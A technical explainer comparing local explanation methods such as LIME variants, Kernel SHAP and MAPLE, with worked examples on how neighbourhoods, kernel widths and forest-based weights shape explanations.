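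The software also adds its own conventions. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's Kernel explainer has selected ten features by default, while the theorem requires a fit with no such limit. For a table with 20 columns, which has about a million subsets, the explainer evaluates the model 2,088 times by default. Kernel SHAP also samples subsets heuristically, as *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out before proposing a scheme with proven accuracy. Better sampling brings an estimate closer to the Shapley values for a given background, but it doesn't determine which background to use.

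### What each rule fixes and leaves open

The last column gives each method's result for the loan applicant's debt, where LIME's default is −0.038 and the true local effect is +0.10.

| Method | What the rule fixes | What the user still chooses | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiLIME | The kernel width, for a given R² | The acceptable R², and how to draw the points | −0.047, 0 or +0.056, for targets of 0.895, 0.90 and 0.95 |
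| LINEX | How to combine fits that disagree | The neighbourhoods to compare, including their widths | 0, for widths of 1.30 and 0.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | The weights, with no width or penalty | The background data | +0.019, +0.075 or 0, for the three backgrounds above |

OptiLIME and Kernel SHAP make the remaining choice harder to overlook. OptiLIME can't search until the user sets a target, and SHAP's Kernel explainer won't run until the user supplies background data, whereas LIME has a default kernel width.

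## Sampling from a deliberately chosen neighbourhood

In a table with an ordinary number of columns, LIME draws hardly any points close to the instance, and a better weighting rule can't fix that. Other methods change where the points come from.

### Drawing close points instead of down-weighting distant ones

The justification is an identity mentioned earlier: weighting points is equivalent to drawing them from a different distribution. Tan and colleagues built GLIME on it, and Gaudel and colleagues had proved it a year before. Let P(z) be the probability that LIME draws the point z, π(z) the point's kernel weight, and Z the average weight over all draws. Then

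average weighted loss = Σ P(z) × π(z) × loss(z)

= Z × Σ P̃(z) × loss(z), with P̃(z) = P(z) × π(z) / Z

The factor Z is the same for every candidate surrogate, so the surrogate that minimises the first sum also minimises the second. Since the probabilities P̃(z) sum to one, a program can draw points from P̃ and weight them equally.

The target is the same, but the number of points needed can be very different. A standard formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives a rough comparison. For a table with ten columns:

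| Kernel width | Average matching columns | LIME points worth 5,000 direct draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2.67 | 5,080 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 8,800 |
| 0.5 | 7.11 | 9.8 million |

Direct sampling is barely more efficient at the default width, because the default weights hardly vary. At a width of 0.5, which gives the loan applicant's debt coefficient its correct sign, direct sampling makes a local explanation practical even for a table with ten columns.

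The two objectives are identical only if the ridge penalty is divided by Z, which would make it about 35,000 times larger at a width of 0.5. In practice users would leave the penalty at 1, and 5,000 equally weighted points easily outweigh it. Part of the gain therefore comes from a relatively weaker penalty. This is probably the smaller part, since Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty from LIME made its explanations only slightly more stable.

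### GLIME's distributions

GLIME lets the user choose the sampling distribution. Tan and colleagues tested two kinds on images:

- **Binomial.** Each superpixel stays visible with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This has the same target as LIME with Euclidean distance.
- **Noise.** GLIME adds Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise of scale σ to the image's own feature values, without hiding anything.

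The noise versions need no replacement colour. When Tan and colleagues ran LIME with five plain colours and the patch average, agreement on the top superpixel stayed below 0.7 on the Jaccard index even with more than 2,000 perturbed images. But the coefficients of a linear fit to Gaussian noise estimate the model's average slope around the image, not the effect of removing a patch. This is similar to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients.

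The next table shows the agreement on the top 20 superpixels across ten random seeds, for 100 ImageNet photographs with 1,024 samples each. ALIME, the comparison method, weights points by distances computed with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its inputs. The second column is calculated from the binomial formula.

| σ | Hidden superpixels out of 20, on average | Binomial | Gaussian | ALIME |
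|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

The best score in the table, 0.998, is probably the least meaningful. If the experiment followed the published formula, only about one run in 430 at σ = 0.25 would include any altered images. Every other run would fit a surrogate to 1,024 copies of the same photograph, so the surrogate couldn't distinguish one superpixel from another. The score would then mostly measure agreement between empty explanations. The Gaussian results are more convincing, because every sample differs from the original and the scores hardly depend on σ.

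To test local fidelity, Tan and colleagues drew points within a given radius of the image and measured the surrogate's error on them. Fidelity peaked at radii larger than σ. Laplace noise usually gave the highest fidelity, though Gaussian noise sometimes did better at larger radii. The user must therefore choose both a noise scale and a noise shape, and neither corresponds directly to the size of the region being explained.

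GLIME's explanations also scored higher than LIME's when ten people rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped to reveal the cause of the error, and GLIME scored 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. Like the fraud experts' verdict on LINEX, these ratings don't show whether the explanations match the model.

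### Small steps around the instance

Smoothed LIME (S-LIME), by Gaudel and colleagues, varies features continuously instead of switching them on or off as LIME does. For an image, it draws a number between 1 − σ and 1 for each superpixel and fades the patch towards black accordingly. For a table, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the instance's values. It then fits a linear model to the samples, weighting them all equally. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, the rate of change of the explained model at the instance.

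In their tuned comparison on COMPAS, Smoothed LIME found all of the features that a logistic regression used, while LIME found 52%. For a small neural network on the same data, the average R² rose from 0.31 with LIME to 0.79 with Smoothed LIME. The first result is better evidence because each method's R² is measured on its own neighbourhood. A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a method that samples closer will almost automatically score higher.

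Smoothed LIME helped little with models whose output changes in steps. For decision trees on the diabetes data, both methods had an R² of 0.46. The loan model has the same problem, since its output is constant within each quarter of a column. A small change to the applicant's income leaves the output at 0.70, so the coefficient is zero. The user has to choose a σ large enough to cross a step without knowing how far away the steps are. The method also can't explain text models, because a word can't be partly deleted.

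Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, add a more flexible surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, works as follows:

1. It picks a random direction from the instance.
2. It picks a random distance, with probabilities set by a Gaussian kernel of width σ and a maximum radius that cuts off the most distant points.
3. It repeats this for each point and records the black-box outputs.
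4. It fits a surrogate made of hinges, terms that are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other.

Across five datasets, three models and six widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older method with the same sampling but a linear surrogate, already achieved a 47.0% reduction, so most of the improvement came from the sampling. Averaging the published errors over the 15 combinations of dataset and model shows where it occurred:

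| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.172 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 × √columns (LIME's default) | 0.422 | 0.174 | 0.147 |

LIME has too few close points at a width of 0.1, but at the default width the problem is how the test points were chosen. Shrestha and colleagues drew them from the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for training, which follows the kernel π alone, while LIME's neighbourhood follows the product of π and P. With ten standardised columns, the default width spreads the test points 2.4 standard deviations in each column, more than twice as far as the data, so LIME's error is measured largely in places where it drew hardly any points. At a width of 1, where the test points are spread about as widely as the data, LEMON's error is only 26% lower than LIME's.

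The hinges also make the explanation harder to read. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all hinges on a feature into one number, but Shrestha and colleagues don't specify how it handles their signs. A sloping straight line built from two hinges at the same threshold has coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, so adding them would give the feature an importance of zero.

### Points at the decision boundary

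If the instance is far from any change of class, sampling close to it may reveal nothing about why the model chose that class. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that a better kernel width or sampling distribution isn't enough to solve this. They centre the sample on a relevant part of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, instead of on the instance. They find this part with Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the instance until it reaches the other class. The user still has to decide how far from that part of the boundary the sampled points may lie.

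Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, place points on both sides of the boundary:

1. ABLE adds noise to the instance to create 150 starting points, at most 0.2 away in standardised units. With six or more columns, nearly all of them lie at exactly that distance, because the method shortens any longer noise vector to 0.2.
2. From each starting point, it runs an adversarial attack, a search for a small change that alters the predicted class.
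3. A second attack moves the resulting point back to the original class. The two points now bracket the boundary.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the 300 points.

The evaluation of ABLE used three neural networks on each of six datasets. It measured stability as the agreement between the top five features before and after a small change to the instance.

| Method | Average R² | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
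|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with a multi-step gradient attack (PGD) | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| ABLE with a single-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ABLE with a black-box attack (HopSkipJump) | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The R² values can't be compared directly across methods, because each method's R² again comes from its own neighbourhood. The stability scores allow a fairer comparison, and their differences are small. Khadka and colleagues write that every version of ABLE was more stable than the other methods on average, but GLIME scored slightly higher than the HopSkipJump version.

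That version is the only one in the table that treats the model as a black box, because the gradient attacks need access to the model's internals. Khadka and colleagues count only 300 queries for the single-step version, but that is the number of points in the final fit and excludes the computation for the attacks. The radius matters little. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, presumably because the attacks move the points to the boundary wherever they start.

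A boundary explanation also covers only the decision, not the model's output. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose output is above 0.50. In the interaction model, everyone with a top-quarter income clears that threshold and nobody else does, so only income affects the decision. A surrogate fitted at the boundary would give debt a coefficient near zero. That is right for an applicant who only wants to know how to get approved. If the interest rate depends on the output, the applicant also needs to know that paying off debt would lower the output by 0.10.

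### Neighbours taken from data

All of these methods generate synthetic points. *DLIME* (2019), developed for medical diagnosis, uses training rows instead. It merges similar rows step by step into clusters, finds the rows nearest to the instance, and picks the cluster that contains most of them. It then fits a linear regression to all the rows in that cluster.

The number of clusters sets the size of the neighbourhood, as the kernel width does in LIME. Dividing a table of 1,000 rows into ten clusters gives an average of 100 rows per cluster, but dividing it into fifty gives only 20, which is few for a regression on ten columns. Cluster borders also cause jumps like those at the edges of LIME's bins, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a border get explanations based on entirely different people.

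*MeLIME* (2020) trains a generator on the data, so it can produce as many realistic points as it needs. It draws points within a neighbourhood of size r around the instance, fits an interpretable model, and keeps drawing until the explanation stops changing. According to Knab and colleagues, generator options include density estimates, variational autoencoders and, for text, word embeddings. MeLIME also shows the user the five sampled points most favourable to the prediction and the five least favourable. But the user has to trust a second learned model. If the generator has learned little about people like this applicant, its points will be unrealistic too, and the explanation won't show it.

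Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *SurvLIMEpy*, calculate the size of the neighbourhood from the data. Their package explains survival models, which predict how the risk of an event such as death develops over time. It draws points from a normal distribution centred on the instance. In each column, the spread is the column's standard deviation multiplied by

b = (4 / (n × (p + 2)))^(1 / (p + 4))

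where n is the number of training rows and p the number of columns. For 1,000 rows and ten columns, b is 0.56. The package then weights the points with the same normal density that it used to draw them. By the identity above, this is equivalent to sampling with a narrower spread of b/√2, or 0.40.

The formula is a standard rule for estimating the density of data, which is a different problem from explaining a model. With a million rows, b would fall to 0.34 even if the model stayed the same, and a model with sharp bends gets the same b as a nearly flat one. DLIME's clusters also don't reflect how the output varies, information that MAPLE adds with its random forest.

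The package also uses less of the data than the term "density estimation" suggests. It uses only the number of rows and each column's standard deviation, so it ignores relationships between columns. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99, the gap between them (in standard deviations) varies 5.6 times as much among the sampled neighbours as among real people.

In simulations with known coefficients, the package's average results were close to the truth, although the worst of 100 repeated runs were much more scattered. The black-box model in these simulations had the same mathematical form as the surrogate, so the results provide little evidence of how the package would perform on more complex models.

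### Points that respect dependencies

*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022) introduces CALIME, which accounts for causal relations between columns when sampling. If a higher income leads people to take on larger debts, a perturbed point with a higher income should tend to have a larger debt too. CALIME infers these relations from a reference dataset and generates points that follow them. Knab and colleagues describe a comparable method for images, MPS-LIME, which links adjacent superpixels in a graph and samples connected groups.

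CALIME's paper reports better stability and fidelity than LIME. Outside tests are useful because Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and they note that many papers compare their method only with the original LIME. When Khadka and colleagues tested CALIME on 18 models, its R² was higher than LIME's for nine, lower for eight and equal for one. Its explanations were less stable than LIME's for all 18, with an average score of 0.435 against 0.878. CALIME took 52 to 65 seconds to produce each explanation.

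This test came from the developers of a competing method, and the preprocessing may have put CALIME at a disadvantage. Khadka and colleagues converted categories to numbers, sometimes arbitrary integers, which makes causal relations harder to find. Still, the stability result directly contradicts the original claim.

Causal sampling may also change the explanation less than its name suggests. If the model is exactly linear, an unpenalised regression gives the same slopes for any set of points that varies enough, so the causal relations make no difference. If the model is curved or its columns interact, the causal relations affect the coefficients by changing the points over which the surrogate averages. But each coefficient still compares points with the other columns held fixed. The income coefficient therefore leaves out the effect that a higher income has through larger debts, although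 a reader might expect a "causality-aware" explanation to include it.

### What replaces the kernel width

| Method | What it needs that LIME doesn't | What sets the size of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| GLIME with noise, Smoothed LIME | Inputs that can change by small amounts | The noise scale |
| HF-LIME | Inputs that can change by small amounts | Still the kernel width, which determines the radius |
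| Laugel and colleagues | A class boundary, and extra model calls to find it | A radius around the boundary |
| ABLE | A class boundary, and gradients or many extra calls | The radius of the starting points |
| DLIME | Enough training rows near the instance | The number of clusters |
| MeLIME | A generator trained on similar data | The neighbourhood size r |
| SurvLIMEpy | The size and spread of the training data | A bandwidth calculated by formula |
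| CALIME | A reference dataset for inferring causal relations | Not the causal relations, which contain no distance |

A noise scale, such as 0.2 standard deviations, is easier to interpret than a LIME kernel width, such as 2.37, because it describes the points that the model receives. The kernel width describes only how LIME discounts points drawn from elsewhere. However, only SurvLIMEpy calculates its noise scale from a formula, and that formula does not take the model into account.

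### Realistic points or separate effects

Realistic points make it harder to separate the effects of columns that move together. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99 and the surrogate's misfit behaves like random noise, the variance of each coefficient is 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times what it would be if the columns were independent. So 5,000 realistic points separate the two effects about as well as 100 points whose columns vary independently. MeLIME can make up for this by drawing more points, but DLIME can't, because its rows are fixed.

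For smooth models, small steps avoid most of the conflict between keeping points realistic and moving each column on its own. Independent noise of 0.1 standard deviations in each column shifts the gap between the two columns by about 0.14, which is also how much the gap normally varies in the data, so the points stay realistic. This is the best argument for Smoothed LIME and the noise versions of GLIME, but it applies only when σ is small.

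Decision trees, categories and words don't allow this compromise, because any change large enough to matter is a jump. Data density is then a poor guide, since it is low for both rare and impossible combinations. Suppose only 2% of past applicants with top-quarter incomes have smaller debts than the applicant. A DLIME cluster of 60 high earners would contain about one such person, too few to reliably estimate how a smaller debt affects the output. Yet the applicant would be in that position after paying off the debt. A 24-year-old with 35 years in work is just as hard to find in the data, but that combination is impossible.

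For someone deciding what to do next, the most useful neighbourhood therefore varies the columns freely and excludes only impossible combinations of values. None of these methods can use the density of the training data to tell which combinations are impossible. Someone who knows the columns has to write the rules, for example that years in work can't exceed age minus 14.

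## How MAPLE learns a neighbourhood from a random forest

MAPLE, like DLIME, takes an instance's neighbours from existing rows, but it uses the responses to decide which rows count. The response is the number the method tries to predict, either a recorded outcome or a black-box model's output. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) builds MAPLE from two earlier methods. SILO supplies the weights, and DStump picks the features. The neighbourhood is supervised, meaning that its shape depends on how the response varies and not only on the distance between inputs.

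### Neighbours that share a leaf

A decision tree sorts rows into leaves by applying yes-or-no tests to one column at a time, such as whether income is above 58,000. For each row, it predicts the average response of the training rows in the same leaf. Each test splits the rows into two groups, and the training algorithm chooses the test so that the responses within each group vary as little as possible. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. The trees differ because the algorithm trains each one on a random sample of the rows and chooses each test from a random subset of the columns.

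A tree makes the same prediction for every row in a leaf, so those rows act as neighbours in its predictions. Lin and Jeon (2006) developed this idea into a theory in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*. A training row is a potential nearest neighbour of an instance if the box with the two at opposite corners contains no other training row. For a k-potential nearest neighbour, the box may contain up to k − 1 other rows. A leaf is also a box, so if it holds k training rows, all of them are k-potential nearest neighbours of any instance that lands there.

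In a table with many columns, an instance has many potential neighbours, and the response values determine which of them the forest uses. Lin and Jeon therefore describe forests as adaptively weighted neighbour methods. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), a review of the theory, notes that nobody has worked out the exact weights for the original forest algorithm. Finding them for a particular table requires fitting a forest.

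The earliest measure of closeness in a forest, as *Supervised similarity learning for corporate bonds using Random Forest proximities* (2022) describes it, counts the trees in which two rows share a leaf. MAPLE also takes the size of each leaf into account:

w(x, xᵢ) = (1/K) × Σₖ cₖ(x, xᵢ) / nₖ(x)

Here x is the instance, xᵢ is a training row and K is the number of trees. The term cₖ(x, xᵢ) is 1 if x and xᵢ share a leaf in tree k and 0 if they don't, and nₖ(x) is the number of training rows in x's leaf in that tree. Each tree divides a total weight of one equally among the rows in that leaf, and the forest averages these weights over the trees. The averaged weights therefore sum to one, and Plumb and colleagues call them the local training distribution.

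### The weights by hand

In a small example, a random forest has two trees and six training rows, with inputs 1 to 6 and responses 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 and 10. The instance to be explained has an input of 2.5. It shares a leaf with rows 1, 2 and 3 in tree A, and with rows 2 and 3 in tree B.

| Input | Response | Share in tree A | Share in tree B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
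| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average of the responses is 1/6 × 1 + 5/12 × 2 + 5/12 × 3 = 2.25. The forest also predicts 2.25, the mean of tree A's prediction of 2 and tree B's prediction of 2.5.

Rows 4, 5 and 6 get no weight because both trees split between 3 and 4. That split reduces the average variance of the responses within the groups from 16.3 to 0.3, far more than any other split would. Row 4 is as far from the instance as row 1, so a kernel based on distance would give them the same weight.

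Dividing by the leaf size is optional, but it has the advantage of reproducing the forest's own predictions. The older count omits this step. Row 1 shares one leaf with the instance and rows 2 and 3 share two each, which gives weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and an average of 2.2. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (2026) puts most forest proximity measures into one framework by separating whether two points share a leaf from how much that tree should count.

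The formula matches the forest's prediction exactly only if every tree trains on all the rows. Most forests give each tree a bootstrap sample, which contains some rows several times and omits others. If tree A drew row 1 twice, row 2 once and row 3 not at all, it would predict 1.33, while the formula would still give 2 for that tree. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) corrects for this with weights that exactly reproduce the forest's predictions for rows left out of a tree's sample. The discrepancy matters less for MAPLE, which doesn't use the forest's average as its prediction.

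### SILO: a line instead of an average

In the example, the forest predicts 2.25 at an input of 2.5, although the nearby responses follow a straight line whose value there is 2.5. The error arises because the neighbours' weighted average input is 2.25, so their weighted average response is the line's value at 2.25.

A local linear fit removes this error. Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression*, proposed SILO, which keeps the forest's weights but uses them in a regression:

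minimise Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) × (yᵢ − β₀ − β·xᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the response of row i, β₀ is the intercept and β holds one slope for each column. SILO's prediction is β₀ + β·x. In the example, the three rows with any weight lie exactly on a line, so the slope is 1 and the prediction is 2.5.

The next table compares the forest neighbourhood with a Gaussian one on the same six rows, for the instances 2.5 and 3, which fall into the same leaves. The Gaussian weights follow the formula in LIME's package, with no penalty.

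| Neighbourhood | Slope at 2.5 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, width 0.5 | 1.28 | 3.98 |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 2.55 | 3.12 |
| Gaussian, very wide | 2.17 | 2.17 |

A narrow enough kernel would also give a slope of 1 at 2.5, but no kernel width gives that slope at 3. Even the narrowest kernel gives rows 2 and 4 the same weight, and the line through them has a slope of 4. LIME could avoid this by querying a black-box model at 2.9 and 3.1, so the example shows a problem with Gaussian kernels only for methods that must use existing rows.

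The explanation at 3 does not show the jump just beyond it. Extending the line to 4 predicts a response of 4, but the actual response is 10. Plumb and colleagues try to detect such jumps by examining the weights.

Bloniarz and colleagues proved that SILO is consistent, meaning its predictions approach the true values as the data grow. SILO can also learn the weights on several machines that don't communicate during training. According to *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019), SILO beat both an untuned random forest and LOESS, a classic local regression that weights rows by distance. The forest comparison is a weak test, since tuning might have closed the gap. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) extended the same idea with a ridge penalty on the slopes and a splitting rule suited to fitting lines in the leaves.

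### Why the forest copes with more columns

Bloniarz and colleagues designed SILO for tables with many columns, where kernels based on Euclidean distance may work poorly. LIME's distance includes even the columns that the model doesn't use. A forest rarely splits on a column that doesn't affect the response, as long as more predictive columns are available, so differences in that column rarely put two rows in different leaves.

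*Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) shows how this changes the shape of the neighbourhood. If trees choose their splits completely at random, the weight falls with distance roughly as

exp(−(log M / p) × Σⱼ |xⱼ − zⱼ|)

where M is the number of leaves, p is the number of columns and the sum adds up the differences between the points x and z in every column. This is close to an ordinary kernel. All columns count equally, and the number of leaves acts as the width, with more leaves making the neighbourhood narrower. When the trees favour informative columns, the kernel becomes narrower along those columns and flatter along the rest.

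In a table with 5,000 rows and ten unrelated columns, only two of which affect the response, a forest that cuts those two columns into quarters and ignores the others gives an instance about 310 neighbours. If neighbours had to fall in the same quarter of all ten columns, there would be practically none. Real forests are between these two cases, because a tree sometimes has only irrelevant columns to choose from at a split.

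### DStump: ranking features at the root

A regression on every feature would be unstable and hard to read, so MAPLE keeps only the most useful ones. It ranks them with DStump, a simplified version of a common method for ranking features in a forest. *Variable Importance Using Decision Trees* (Kazemitabar, Amini and colleagues, 2017) calls the common method TreeWeight. TreeWeight adds up how much each feature reduces the variance of the responses over all the splits in a tree. Because TreeWeight is extremely hard to analyse mathematically, the paper proposes DStump, which uses only the first split, at the root of the tree.

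The original DStump doesn't need a whole tree. For each feature, it sorts the rows by that feature, cuts them at the midpoint and computes the variance of the responses in the lower half. A low variance means knowing the feature narrows down the response. DStump then selects the features with the lowest variances.

MAPLE applies the idea to the roots of an entire forest. The score of feature j is

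sⱼ = Σₖ [the root of tree k splits on j] × rₖ

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and rₖ is the reduction in variance from that split. In the example with six rows, a root that splits between 3 and 4 reduces the variance by 16.0. Suppose the table has a second column with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Splitting on it reduces the variance by only 1.8. If seven of ten trees split on the first column at the root and three on the second, the scores are 112 and 5.3.

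Kazemitabar and colleagues proved that DStump finds the relevant features with high probability if the table has enough rows. In the simplest case, a linear model with unrelated columns where s of the p features are relevant and equally strong, the number of rows has to grow like s² × log(p − s). Lasso needs only s × log(p − s), so with ten relevant features DStump needs about ten times as many rows, ignoring constants. *Optimal Sparse Recovery with Decision Stumps* (2023) later reported nearly tight rates for single-split selection under several practical distributions.

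Kazemitabar and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,024 rows and 200 features, 5 to 100 of them relevant. On linear data, DStump was only slightly worse than Lasso. When they added exponential terms, DStump's performance fell less than Lasso's, which approached random guessing as the number of relevant features grew.

These guarantees don't carry over directly to MAPLE, because its trees search for the best split instead of cutting at the midpoint, and only some of the columns are available at the root. The theorems also exclude interactions, and in the simulations with interactions, TreeWeight outperformed the other methods, including DStump.

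The loan model in which income and debt interact shows the weakness. Splitting all past applicants at the top quarter of income gives two groups with average outputs of 0.625 and 0.375. Splitting them at the top quarter of debt gives averages of 0.40 and 0.45, because debt's effect on high earners partly cancels its opposite effect on everyone else. The income split therefore reduces variance 25 times as much as the debt split. If half of the past applicants had the higher income instead of a quarter, the two effects would cancel completely and debt would score zero at the root, even though it changes every applicant's output by 0.10.

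The ranking is also the same for every instance, so a feature that matters only to a small group may be left off the list even for that group. *Local MDI+* (2025) describes a way to produce rankings for individual instances from a forest, and reports that it beat LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, at identifying the features relevant to each instance. It was better by an average of 10% in downstream tasks on twelve datasets.

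### The MAPLE procedure

MAPLE combines these parts in five steps.

1. It sets some rows aside for validation and fits a random forest to the rest.
2. It gives every feature its score sⱼ and ranks the features.
3. It chooses d, the number of features to keep. For each candidate value it predicts the responses of the validation rows with a local regression on the top d features, and it keeps the value with the lowest error.
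4. For the instance, it computes the weight w(x, xᵢ) of every training row.
5. It solves the weighted regression on the d selected features:

minimise Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) × (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)²

The inner sum runs over only the selected features, and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in row i. The slopes βⱼ are the explanation, and β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ is the prediction for the instance. If d equals the number of columns, MAPLE is the same as SILO.

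The first three steps happen once per table, and the last two happen for every instance. In NIPS's published reviews of *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), which use the method's earlier name, SLIM, one reviewer called it inefficient to solve a new regression each time. But LIME also solves a new regression for every instance, and it needs thousands of new calls to the model to do so.

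More importantly, the same reviewer pointed out that in step 3, the value of d that gives the best predictions on the validation rows isn't necessarily the one that gives the most accurate explanation. The reviewer suggested that when MAPLE explains another model, the user could choose d by testing how well the local regression predicts that model's response to changes in the input. That would fit the choice of d to the purpose of explaining the model, but the user would have to decide how large the changes should be.

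### Predictor or explainer

Plumb and colleagues use MAPLE in two ways, which differ only in what the responses yᵢ are.

When MAPLE is the predictor, it replaces the black-box model, and its local regression is fitted to recorded outcomes, such as whether past applicants repaid their loans. The explanation is faithful because the regression itself produces the prediction, and its slopes describe exactly how. However, the slopes are specific to one instance. If the applicant's income changes, the weights on the training examples change too, and MAPLE fits a different line.

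When MAPLE explains a black-box model, the responses are that model's outputs, yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The forest learns where those outputs change, and the regression becomes a local surrogate whose fidelity has to be measured, as with LIME. The SHAP package includes MAPLE as an explainer that needs only a background dataset and a function that returns the model's outputs. An option multiplies each slope by the difference between the instance's value and the column's mean, which makes the results roughly comparable to SHAP values.

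When MAPLE is used to explain another model, it needs that model's outputs only on the existing rows. With 1,000 rows, it calls the model 1,000 times and can then use the forest to explain any number of instances. LIME's default settings call the model 5,000 times per instance, so explaining 200 applicants takes a million calls.

MAPLE can also give the loan applicant's debt the correct sign. Suppose every tree separates top-quarter incomes from the rest, and the regression keeps debt and uses the same on/off features as LIME. MAPLE then gives weight only to high earners, among whom a large debt raises the output by 0.10, so the coefficient is +0.10, compared with −0.038 under LIME's default. MAPLE normally uses raw values, so it would give a slope per unit of debt instead.

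This result depends on the trees not splitting too finely. At least some of them have to leave large and small debts in the same leaf. If every tree separates the two, the applicant's neighbours all have large debts and the same output of 0.70, and the regression can't estimate the effect of debt because the output doesn't vary.

Relying on existing rows also limits what MAPLE can reveal about a model. MAPLE would never give the model the impossible 24-year-old with 35 years in work, so that combination would neither distort an explanation nor expose a fault in the model. Like DLIME, MAPLE has trouble separating the effects of correlated columns.

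### The choices MAPLE removes

- **The distance function.** Two rows are close if they often share a leaf, so nobody has to decide how a difference of 10,000 in income compares with ten years of age. Measuring income in thousands leaves the weights unchanged.
- **The kernel width.** The size of the neighbourhood follows from the splits and can differ between instances, without a separate search for each one. The forest's own settings, such as the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf, take over part of the width's role.
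- **The random perturbations.** MAPLE draws no synthetic points, so it also needs no bins to draw from. Once it has fitted the forest, running it again on the same instance gives exactly the same explanation. Fitting a new forest with another seed changes the weights, but these differences shrink as the number of trees grows, and extra trees require no further calls to the black-box model.

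## How accurate MAPLE's explanations are compared with LIME's

MAPLE removes the kernel width, but this helps only if its explanations describe the black-box model at least as well as LIME's. Plumb and colleagues compared the two with a score that covers the model's outputs both at the instance and near it.

### Scoring an explanation beyond the instance

The simplest check of a local surrogate compares its output with the model's at the instance x. A surrogate can pass this check without explaining anything. If its intercept equals the model's output at x and its slopes are all zero, its error at x is zero for any model. For the loan applicant with an output of 0.70, this surrogate would predict 0.70 whatever the income and debt.

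Plumb and colleagues therefore keep the explanation made at x and test it on other inputs x′ close by:

causal local metric = average of (gₓ(x′) − f(x′))²

Here gₓ is the surrogate for the instance x, and each x′ is x with normal noise of scale σ added to every column. Lower scores are better. "Causal" refers to changing the model's inputs and observing its outputs, not to causes in the data.

If the model is nearly linear around x, the score splits into two parts:

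causal local metric = (error at x)² + σ² × (sum of the squared slope errors)

The factor σ² means that slopes count for little in a narrow test. Suppose a model has one input and a slope of 1, and compare two explanations by the square root of the metric:

| Explanation | At x only | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact at x, slope of 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Too high by 0.15, slope of 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

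At σ = 0.1, the empty explanation still scores better than the one with the correct slope, but at σ = 0.25 it scores worse. How heavily the causal local metric penalises empty explanations therefore depends on σ.

### Three experiments on eight datasets

Plumb and colleagues used eight regression datasets from the public UCI repository and standardised every column, including the response. Their main test used σ = 0.1.

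The first experiment compared MAPLE's prediction error with that of random forests, boosted trees and SILO over 50 trials per dataset. MAPLE generally did at least as well as the others, except on the Music dataset. A user who replaces a random forest with MAPLE would therefore usually lose little or no accuracy.

In the second experiment, MAPLE and LIME both explained MAPLE's predictions. On Autompgs, a dataset on car fuel consumption, MAPLE's error was 0.042 and LIME's was 0.178. MAPLE had a built-in advantage, because its error at x is always zero when it explains itself. The experiment still shows that MAPLE's slopes remain useful a short distance from x, even though MAPLE fits a different line there.

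The third experiment is a fairer comparison because both methods had to explain a separate model, a support vector regression, which fits a function to the data while ignoring errors below a set tolerance. MAPLE had the lower error on seven of the eight datasets. On Housing, for example, its error was 0.206 and LIME's was 0.366. The exception was Crimes, where LIME's error was 0.183 and MAPLE's was 0.232, but that difference was not statistically significant.

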